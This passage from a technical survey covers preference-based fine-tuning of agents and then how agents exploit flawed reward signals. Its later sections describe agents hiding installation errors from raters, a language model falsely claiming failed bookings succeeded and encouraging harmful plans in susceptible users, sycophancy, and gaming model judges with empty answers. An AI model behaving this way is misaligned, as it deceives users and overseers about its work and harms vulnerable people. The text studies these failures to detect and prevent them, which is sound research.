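PGT can also make an agent worse. On the hunting task, STEVE-1's success rate fell from 2.9% to 1.0%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce over this many runs, and in changed scenes it fell from 1% to 0.2%. Successes were rare, so training had few good examples, but that can't fully explain the drop, because STEVE-1 started even lower on a pumpkin task, at 1.3%, and rose to 6.2%.

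For one task, collecting wood, the team repeated the whole procedure from five reference videos. Every tuned goal did better than the best video people had chosen. If this holds for other tasks, a developer can start from any reasonable prompt and use training to find a better goal.

### Why imitating good runs fell short

A simpler method is to train the agent to imitate only the good runs. Zhao and colleagues tried this on four tasks, using twice as many good runs to keep the total amount of data the same. When they trained only the latent goal, imitation lowered performance on three of the four tasks. Success at mining obsidian fell from 42.0% to 18.2%, while preference training raised it to 57.2%. On the wood task, the only one where imitation helped, the average score rose from 3.14 to 3.28, compared with 3.62 for preference training.

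Training the whole policy by imitation worked no better, and obsidian success fell to 15.0%. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to the latent goal.

The team's explanation is that good runs don't show the agent what to avoid. An agent's good and bad runs contain mostly the same actions. A successful run might include a minute of aimless digging before the agent finds obsidian, and imitation reinforces the digging too. In a preference pair, digging that appears in both runs roughly cancels out. This explains why imitation helps little, but not why it does so much damage, since the agent was copying its own successes. The training settings may also be partly responsible for the damage.

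### Human labels and a robot arm

Most of these experiments used the game's reward. In the hill-climbing task, people judged the runs instead, and training used 40 good runs and 40 bad ones. Zhao's team then had people rank new runs and converted the rankings to TrueSkill ratings, which work much like Elo ratings.

In familiar scenes, the original GROOT scored 24.8, the fully fine-tuned version 25.4 and PGT 26.0, each with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With TrueSkill's default settings, PGT's lead of 1.2 over the original means people would prefer its run about 58% of the time. The uncertainty is about as large as the lead, and the team acknowledges that it isn't highly confident in the ranking. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that PGT works with human preferences.

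Zhao and colleagues also tuned OpenVLA, a robot policy, on the simulated LIBERO-goal tasks. OpenVLA takes a written instruction, so training adjusted the vectors for the instruction's words rather than one vector for a video. They report that this improved the robot's behaviour without changing the rest of the model. They used only ten good and ten bad runs per task, and raised $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 for one task on which OpenVLA failed too often.

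The update is larger here than in GROOT, but still tiny compared with the model's seven billion parameters. Each word or word fragment has a vector of 4,096 numbers, so an instruction of ten fragments has about 41,000 numbers to adjust.

### The goal, adapters or the whole policy

Between tuning the goal and tuning everything lie adapters, which change the policy through a small number of trainable weights. Three kinds appear in the comparison with GROOT:

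- **LoRA** leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds a correction to some of them, built from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In GROOT, LoRA trains 393,000 numbers in all.
- **BitFit** trains only the constants that the network adds at each layer, about 80,000 numbers.
- **VeRA** resembles LoRA but fixes the thin matrices at random values and trains only the factors that scale them, about 15,000 numbers.

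All of them used the same kind of preference pairs as PGT. Zhao and colleagues tested them in the three training scenes and in three new ones per task. The new scenes differed from the training scenes in one or more of starting place, landscape type, tool in hand and object position. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the training scenes and the second is for the new ones. Wood and mining are average scores, and the rest are success rates in percent.

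| Task | Before | Whole policy | LoRA | BitFit | VeRA | Latent goal (PGT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 3.14 / 3.88 | 3.46 / 4.04 | 3.47 / 4.09 | 3.55 / 3.91 | 3.39 / 4.16 | 3.62 / 4.22 |
| Stonecutter | 31.0 / 20.0 | 62.2 / 21.2 | 49.4 / 19.8 | 48.6 / 18.0 | 52.2 / 18.8 | 44.6 / 23.4 |
| Mining | 4.91 / 3.90 | 6.00 / 4.77 | 6.52 / 5.17 | 5.37 / 4.42 | 5.76 / 4.67 | 6.58 / 5.38 |
| Hunting | 31.2 / 20.8 | 39.8 / 21.0 | 39.8 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 25.2 | 42.0 / 27.4 | 39.8 / 21.6 |
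| Pumpkin | 48.3 / 16.6 | 58.4 / 22.2 | 50.4 / 19.6 | 56.2 / 20.8 | 52.8 / 22.4 | 57.8 / 25.8 |
| Obsidian | 42.0 / 4.2 | 62.2 / 6.0 | 71.2 / 10.6 | 55.8 / 6.2 | 57.8 / 2.6 | 57.2 / 8.2 |

The stonecutter task is the clearest example of how full fine-tuning can fail. Full fine-tuning raised GROOT's success rate from 31.0% to 62.2% in the three familiar scenes but barely changed it in changed scenes. The policy had apparently learned something about the familiar scenes rather than how to make a stonecutter. PGT gained less in the familiar scenes but kept more of its gain in the changed ones.

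In changed scenes, PGT beat full fine-tuning on all six tasks, by a reported average of 13.4%. The gaps are small, and if each rate comes from 500 runs, chance alone could explain any one of the four differences in success rate. But if the two methods were equally good, PGT would have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning on all six tasks. The advantage is therefore probably real, at least when the training data comes from only three scenes. Full fine-tuning might catch up with data from thirty.

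The case for PGT over adapters is weaker. PGT was best on four of the six tasks in changed scenes, but all three adapters beat it at hunting, and LoRA also beat it at obsidian. The number of trainable weights doesn't predict how the methods rank. LoRA trains 26 times as many weights as VeRA, but it generalised better than VeRA on obsidian and worse on hunting.

PGT also protects the agent's other skills because it never changes the policy. Tuning a goal for hunting can't make the agent worse at mining. Each task needs only its own goal of 512 numbers, or about two kilobytes. An adapter offers the same protection if the developer stores one per task and loads it only for that task. A LoRA adapter for GROOT would take about 1.6 megabytes, which is still small.

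It is also unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent. The team fully fine-tuned the policy on four tasks in a row and took no measures against forgetting. In changed scenes, success on obsidian, the first task, rose from 6.0% right after training on it to 6.8% after all four tasks, while success on pumpkin, the second, fell from 23.6% to 20.4%. PGT did better on all three tasks tested in changed scenes, but mainly because it generalised better from the start. Four tasks may be too few for serious forgetting to appear.

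### GRAPE: updating a robot policy

A tuned latent goal helps with only one task. If a robot has to do better across many instructions, including new ones, updating the policy may be more practical. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this by training OpenVLA through LoRA. It uses the same direct loss over whole runs as PGT, comparing pairs of runs that start from the same state.

The ranking is largely automatic. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping an object and carrying it, and a vision model marks key points in the image. A language model then writes a cost for each stage according to the developer's aim, which can be task success, safety or speed. The score of a run combines three parts:

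$$R(\tau) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\tau) + \lambda_2 \prod_i e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3 I_{\text{success}}.$$

The first part measures how likely the policy was to produce the run, the second depends on the stage costs $C_i$, and the third is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set their relative importance. With stage costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$. For each task, the method pairs each of the $m$ best runs with each of the $m$ worst, trains on those $m^2$ pairs, and collects new runs with the updated policy.

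Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage terms instead of adding the costs, to reflect that a bad early stage harms later ones. But the product of $e^{-C_i}$ over the stages equals $e^{-\sum_i C_i}$, so this part alone ranks runs exactly as the sum of the costs would.

The likelihood part can also outweigh the success part. A run of 100 steps in which the policy gave every action a probability of 0.9 has a log-likelihood of about −10.5, while the success part adds at most 1 before weighting. Unless $\lambda_1$ is small, the ranking mostly favours short runs and actions the policy already makes likely. A rare success by an unusual route would then rank too low, although the policy may have the most to learn from such runs.

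The tests on a real robot covered 30 tasks. Some resembled the training tasks, and others changed the surroundings, objects, actions or wording. All the policies had first learned to imitate the same demonstrations.

| Policy | Familiar tasks (% success) | All tasks (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Octo, imitation | 20 | 5.7 |
| OpenVLA, imitation | 45 | 32.3 |
| OpenVLA, step-by-step DPO | 50 | 39.3 |
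| OpenVLA, GRAPE | 67.5 | 50.3 |

The percentages are consistent with 300 runs per policy. If so, GRAPE's 11-point lead over step-by-step DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Collisions fell by 37.4% when the costs were written for safety, and runs became 11.2% shorter when they were written for efficiency.

These results differ from those in Minecraft, where updating the policy generalised poorly, possibly because GRAPE's training data was more varied. GRAPE trained one policy on runs from many tasks, so memorising a single scene would have helped little. Zhao's team fine-tuned GROOT on one task in three scenes. GRAPE also used an adapter, and adapters did fairly well in Minecraft too. No experiment compares GRAPE and PGT on the same robot, so their gains can't be ranked.

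### PREFINE: adding a safety preference

Sometimes an agent already does its task, but dangerously. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, started from simulated robots trained for high reward regardless of safety and updated the whole policy to make it safer. For each task they used 100 recorded runs that were safe and earned a high reward, and only 20 unsafe ones, because unsafe runs are hard to collect. The agent didn't act in the environment during this training.

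PREFINE doesn't compare the recorded runs with each other. At each state in a safe run, it samples an action from the current policy and treats the recorded action as better. At each state in an unsafe run, it treats the sampled action as better. For a safe run, the loss at each step is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+ \mid s),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in log-ratios between the recorded action $a^+$ and the sampled one. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the policy for imitating the safe run.

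That imitation term addresses a weakness of the direct loss. The loss depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between the two actions' log-ratios, so it can improve even when the better action becomes less likely. If the log-ratio falls from 0 to −1 for the better action and from 0 to −3 for the worse one, $\Delta$ rises to 2 and the loss improves, but the better action is only 37% as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other actions, which may be useless. When Verma's team removed the imitation term, costs fell further but the reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

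The assumed labels are also noisy, because a sampled action can be safer than the recorded one. The reported share of contradictory comparisons fell during early training from about 70% to 62% on one task and from 54% to 38% on another. The imitation term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions while it learns from these unreliable comparisons.

The benchmark counts a cost below 1 as safe. The table shows four of the 12 tasks and the average over all 12.

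| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| Ball, running | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Car, circling | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of 12 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

Tuning made the policies much safer. Every starting policy exceeded the limit, and 11 of the 12 tuned ones stayed below it, all except the circling car. Verma and colleagues say the tuned policies kept expert-level performance, but the average reward fell by a quarter, and the running ball lost more than half of its reward. Some loss is expected when speed itself is unsafe.

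Imitating only the safe runs was again weaker than PREFINE, meeting the safety limit on six of the 12 tasks and earning less reward on average. Training with PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on one of the tasks, while two other, more elaborate safety methods took more than ten hours. The safety labels came from the benchmark's known costs, so the results don't show how PREFINE performs with human judgments of safety.

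### When each choice suits

PGT suits a capable agent that responds badly to the available prompts, especially if the developer has runs from only a few scenes and wants the agent to work elsewhere. It also suits an agent with a handful of recurring tasks, since storing a vector for each is easy. But a preference such as "don't hit people" should hold under every goal. With PGT, the developer would have to tune each latent goal separately, and the preference would not carry over to new goals. Updating the policy, as PREFINE does, is the more natural choice for such preferences.

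An adapter is a sensible next step when the best latent goal still isn't good enough. Full fine-tuning needs more varied data, but it can be worthwhile when the agent will work in the few places where it trained. A robot that always makes the same part at the same bench may benefit from learning that bench in detail.

The choice can also depend on how hard it is to collect runs. If each run takes a minute, the 360 runs in PGT's main setting take six hours, not counting the time to put objects back. Zhao and colleagues accept that PGT may not suit robots for which trial runs are expensive or risk damage. OPPO and PREFINE avoid this problem because they learn from recordings.

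Above all, PGT needs a base agent that sometimes succeeds, or at least makes visible progress. An agent with a success rate of 1.2% would need about 15,000 runs to produce 180 successes, and 30% of 100-run batches would contain none. When there are fewer successes, more of the "good" half of the data consists of failures that happened to score slightly better than the others.

GROOT never completed a task with a trident when it followed ordinary gameplay videos, so PGT had no good runs to use. The team then recorded 20 human runs and trained the latent goal to imitate them. After that, GROOT succeeded, but rarely. The policy evidently had some of the skill already, and those successes could give PGT the good runs it needs. If demonstrations produce no success either, the skill is probably missing, and the developer will have to train the policy itself.

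## Errors in the preference signal that an agent can exploit

Whether training adjusts a latent goal or a whole policy, it moves the agent towards whatever the preference signal scores highly. Some errors in the signal only slow this down. Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of failed runs and rejects a tenth of successful ones, whatever the agent does. If the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, the judge accepts a share of

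$$0.25(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.25 + 0.65p.$$

The agent can raise this number only by succeeding more often.

An agent can exploit errors in the preference signal when the error rate depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of failures in which a robot drops a cup on the floor, but 80% of those in which the gripper stops just above the plate. The agent can raise its acceptance rate by stopping above the plate instead of dropping the cup, even though it still fails. Ranking runs by reward has a similar weakness, since it favours a risky action that usually earns slightly more reward than the alternative but occasionally earns far less.

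An imperfect judge can still be worth training on. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a vision-language model to judge each run from its final screenshot. Training on the raw verdicts raised the success rate by about 7.5 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Treating the judge's mistakes as random noise and correcting for them added another 5.1 points.

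### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model learns which measurements go with being preferred. If two measurements move together in the labelled runs, the labels can't show which one matters. Suppose a robot arm has to touch a target, and the true score is minus its distance from the target. Arms that reach the target also happen to move a little faster, so the network learns the score

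$$-\text{distance} + 0.1 \times \text{speed}.$$

If distances in the labelled runs range from 0 to 5 and speeds from 0 to 2, speed adds at most 0.2, and the network ranks nearly every pair correctly. But an arm that stays at distance 5 and spins at a speed of 60 scores $-5 + 6 = 1$, more than any labelled run could get.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They took an expert agent, replaced some of its actions with random ones, and ranked the resulting runs by the true reward, which gave about 52,000 labelled pairs per task. They fitted a reward model to the pairs, then trained one new agent on that model and another on the true reward for comparison.

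| Task | Agent trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0 |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3 |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3 |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0 |

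Before agent training, the reward models ranked between 93% and 98% of new pairs correctly. But in all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse agent the higher score.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the labelled runs, and the spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in those runs. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target when the folded arm wasn't spinning.

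The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Its reward model gave higher rewards for smaller signed distances between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth (−10) therefore scored better than one at the mouth (0). In the labelled runs, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, where the two distances are the same. When Tien's team removed irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, the reaching agent improved greatly, but the feeding agent did not, because its reward model had misused a relevant measurement.

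Errors in the labels made the agents do much worse, even though the reward models still ranked test pairs accurately. Some simulated raters chose at random between similar runs, while others gave earlier events less weight, skipped pairs of bad runs, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. In one comparison, reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models with less training data and an accuracy of 98.5%. The test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so accuracy on them didn't show how the models would score spinning arms.

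Random errors can also lead to exploitable ones. An agent can't directly exploit a rater who sometimes presses the wrong button. But these mistakes weaken the evidence about which measurements matter, so a network trained on the rater's answers may come to rely on a measurement the agent can exploit.

### Learning the wrong goal

Two possible goals can also coincide so often that the recordings barely distinguish them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this with six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Since successful agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success in the recordings. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will also reward an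 agent for standing still anywhere.

On the simplest task, the standard method's average return was 12.9 over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 8.2. When the grid also contained lava, the average was 8.7 and the standard deviation 12.8. The results varied so much because the reward model learned the right goal in some repetitions and the wrong one in others.

Chen and colleagues did better by choosing the most informative runs to label and having the labeller place them in a complete ranking. This raised the two averages to 18.1 and 17.7 and cut both standard deviations to about 2. The evidence is modest because there were so few repetitions. No method did well when the agent had to find a particular door.

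An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the video game CoinRun, agents were trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. They could learn to run to the right instead, because this earned the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that has learned to run right still plays skilfully but runs past the coin.

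The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, whereas in the spinning-arm experiment the reward itself was wrong. A more accurate reward would therefore not help in CoinRun, where the agent needs to train on levels with the coin in other places.

A goal-conditioned agent can misinterpret the goal it receives, as STEVE-1 did when it responded to a video of a log tower by collecting logs. Tuning a latent goal on a few scenes carries a similar risk. If the trees in those scenes always stand beside a lake, the tuned goal may end up meaning "go to the lake". Labelling more runs from the same scenes won't help, since the intended goal and "go to the lake" lead to the same labels.

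### What the labeller cannot see

In 2017, people judging a simulated robot hand mistakenly thought it was grasping an object. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. Even careful raters can make this mistake, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. They assume that a rater sees an observation $o$ of a run and forms a belief $B$ about which run $\tau'$ really took place. The rater then judges the run by its average true return $G$ under that belief:

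$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\left[G(\tau')\right].$$

A reward model learns this perceived return from the labels, even with unlimited comparisons. The difference between the perceived and true return is the overestimation error if the perceived return is higher, and the underestimation error if it is lower.

The theory compares the trained agent with the best possible agent by the true objective and defines two failures:

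- **Deceptive inflation** means that raters overestimate the trained agent more on average, and its perceived return is higher. The agent looks better than it is.
- **Overjustification** means that raters underestimate the trained agent less on average, but its true return is lower. The agent gives up some real value to make a good impression.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The argument also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same labels.

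### A hidden error message

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5.

The agent can also run the installation with error messages suppressed. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves the same log as stopping after installing the driver. The rater would dislike a hidden failure, so it carries an additional penalty of $r$.

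Let $q$ be the probability that a rater who sees only the driver in the log assigns to a hidden failure. The perceived return of that log is

$$(1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot (1 - 5 - r) = 1 - q(5+r).$$

An openly reported failure has a return of $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding the failure looks better whenever $1 - q(5+r) > -4$, which means

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not can still favour hiding it. If $r = 45$, the threshold falls to 10%, because a hidden failure is then so bad that even a slight suspicion of one makes a silent log look worse than an openly reported failure.

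The table shows two cases with $r = 1$. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater estimates a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater estimates a 90% chance of a hidden failure.

| After installing the driver | Case 1: true return | Case 1: perceived return | Case 2: true return | Case 2: perceived return |
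|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training chooses to suppress errors, and the rater overestimates the result by 1.5 on average. This is deceptive inflation.

In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the rater is so suspicious of a silent log that training makes the agent attempt, with errors visible, an installation that is almost certain to fail. The true return falls from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Making the rater more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best choice, but no level of suspicion makes it look best to the rater. This is because trying with errors suppressed leaves the same log as stopping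 if the installation fails, and a better one if it succeeds.

Lang's team also trained agents on comparisons by simulated raters. In this example, the agents changed behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold. This confirms the calculation, but only in a tiny environment with raters who followed the assumed model.

The rater's errors would cancel on average if the rater knew exactly how often the agent hides failures and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Before training, the agent may hardly ever suppress an error, so a rater who trusts a log that shows no errors is usually right. Training then makes hidden failures common, and the rater's belief becomes wrong unless the rater learns of the change.

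A reward model may also lack information that the labeller had. In another feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, the labels still reflected whether food reached the patient, but the reward model's input didn't include the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth after spilling what was on it. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without information about the food, so the task was learnable and the failure came from the reward model's missing input.

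### Users who reward agreement

Users of language-model agents often can't see what the agent does in the background. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to react badly if the agent mentioned an error. After training, the agent claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

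In another setting, simulated users asked a chatbot for support with a personal problem, and some of them approved when it encouraged harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users reacted this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else normal advice. The users came with descriptions that hinted at how easily they could be influenced, so recognising the susceptible ones may have been easier than it would be in practice.

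Telling users what they want to hear is close to sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell which users want agreement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied the share of users, from none to half, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

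The models then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate at 34–36%, and each ten-point increase in the percentage of such users raised it by three to four points. Asking to be told if they were wrong made little difference for at-fault posters. Across the training runs in which a quarter or half of the users sought validation, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

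The model endorsed posters more often, whether or not they were at fault, but it was no worse than before at distinguishing between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden goals. Since the model couldn't identify the users who wanted agreement, it could please more of them only by agreeing more with everyone.

When each user's goal was stated during training, the model endorsed validation-seeking posters at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. The same error in the signal can therefore produce general flattery or flattery aimed at particular people, depending on what information the agent has about its users.

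The effect also appeared when another model rated the whole conversation without knowing the user's private goal. The conversation still included the user's reactions, so the rating probably reflected the user's preference for agreement. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to real users, because the experiment used simulated users and relied mainly on one language model.

### Judges that accept empty answers

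Model judges sometimes accept an answer because of its form, even when it contains no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhou and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses an agent would exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a model judge's verdict as the only reward.

Their prediction uses what they call exposure, which is how often the agent produces a certain kind of empty answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the agent writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, they earn about three rewards per step. If 0.5% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, they earn about one. Training should reinforce the first kind sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

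The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure was exploited first. Choosing the kind that the judge accepted most often would have predicted the first exploited kind in only six.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's safety. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was vulnerable in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was vulnerable in one. The more accurate judge accepted certain empty answers far more often.

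Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores each of eight answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. An accepted answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only accepted one, so training reinforces it strongly.

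The original model produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them more often. Without doing this, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. These experiments therefore don't show that exploitation is inevitable, because an agent can't exploit an error in the judge until it comes across it.

Exploitation doesn't require changing the agent's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved an agent only by rewriting its prompt. The judge scored explanations too highly if they contained certain keywords, and the program rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The score rose, although the passage added no meaning. The team had adjusted a judge until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a small sample, but it matched only 52% on the full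 set of 54 software projects.

Sun and colleagues found that judges rely on the agent's own account, so an agent that operates a computer could earn a better verdict just by reporting success more convincingly.

### When success and exploitation rise together

Models that judge robot behavior can make basic mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a model designed for robotics gave full marks to a run that failed to open a drawer and two out of five to one that opened it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent solely on a vision-language model's judgments. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

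Exploitation is harder to notice when the agent also gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a run from camera images and the written instruction. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of whether the drawer had opened. They tested the resulting policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table. A wrong-drawer run opens the upper drawer and fails at the requested task.

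| Policy | Success, simulation (%) | Wrong drawer, simulation (%) | Success, real robot (%) | Wrong drawer, real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the true result | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training with Robometer raised success but also made wrong-drawer runs much more common, so a developer who looked only at success would conclude that it had worked. The control shows that the same training could have raised success without such a large increase in wrong-drawer runs. A second reward model had the same effect as Robometer.

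Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. The target distribution behind DPO reweights each run's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the run's reward. If we use each group's average score as the reward for every run in it and set $\beta = 0.5$ for illustration, successes rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, while the lower-scoring failures become less common.

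A reward model can therefore encourage a failure without ranking it above success, as long as the failure outscores the runs it replaces. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block more often. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

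### Telling exploitation from failure to learn

An agent that performs poorly after training may have exploited errors in the signal, or it may have learned very little. Scoring some good runs with the same signal can show which happened. If the agent's bad runs score higher than the good ones, the signal is wrong. If the good runs score higher, the signal ranked these runs correctly and the agent failed to learn to produce good ones, perhaps because it explored too little or lacked the skill.

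Tien and colleagues applied this test by scoring their two agents with the learned reward, and the bad agent scored higher in every task. A developer without an agent trained on the true reward can instead have a person perform the task a few times. If the preference signal comes from a human or model judge, the developer can ask the judge to compare a demonstration directly with one of the agent's runs.

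It also helps to track the signal's score and the true result during training:

| Signal's score | True result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls or stays poor | Exploitation, if good runs don't score higher |
| Stays flat | Stays poor | Failure to learn |
| Rises | Improves, but one kind of failure becomes more common | Exploitation alongside real learning |
| Rises | Improves in training scenes but is poor in new ones | A wrong goal, or overfitting to the scenes |

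The condition in the first row matters because a signal may correctly reward partial progress. An agent that has learned to walk to the trees but can't yet chop them will earn a better score and still bring home no wood. If runs that bring wood home score higher still, further training may solve the problem.

The best evidence for the third row is a control trained the same way on the true result. If the failure becomes equally common in the control, the policy or the training method is probably the cause. Zhang's team used a similar control, training without any validation-seeking users, and endorsements no longer increased.

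A rise in the share of failures that a judge accepts is weaker evidence of exploitation. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a robot that sometimes held an object above a tray without putting it down. After training, the robot made fewer of these errors that the judge accepted, but the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining failures. The judge's mistakes couldn't have guided the robot, because the training data had been filtered by the true results.

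For example, a judge might accept 10 of 40 such failures before training and 5 of 10 afterwards. Its error rate on failures rises from 25% to 50%, although the number of accepted failures halves, because the agent has stopped making the obvious failures and the remaining ones are hard to see. A rise in the number of accepted failures, compared with a control trained on the true result, would be much stronger evidence of exploitation.

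## How stronger optimisation turns small errors into failures

A preference signal can score nearly all of an agent's current runs correctly and still cause the agent to fail under strong enough optimisation. If the signal gives a very high score to a bad kind of run, continued training makes such runs more common, even if they were rare at first.

### A flaw in one run in a thousand

Suppose a reference policy produces three kinds of run:

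| Kind of run | Share of runs | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 5 | −1 |

The score is wrong only for the flawed runs, so its average error is 0.001 × 6 = 0.006. If we draw two runs of different kinds, the score ranks them correctly 98.9% of the time. Checking a sample may also miss the flawed runs. A batch of 360 runs, the number in Preference Goal Tuning's main setting, contains no flawed run 70% of the time.

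Now apply the target distribution behind DPO, which reweights runs by $e^{R/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| | Good runs | Flawed runs | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.210 | 0.142 | 0.03 |
| β = 1.5 | 17.4% | 2.5% | 0.299 | 0.149 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.769 | 0.094 | 0.49 |
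| β = 0.5 | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.685 | −0.900 | 6.2 |

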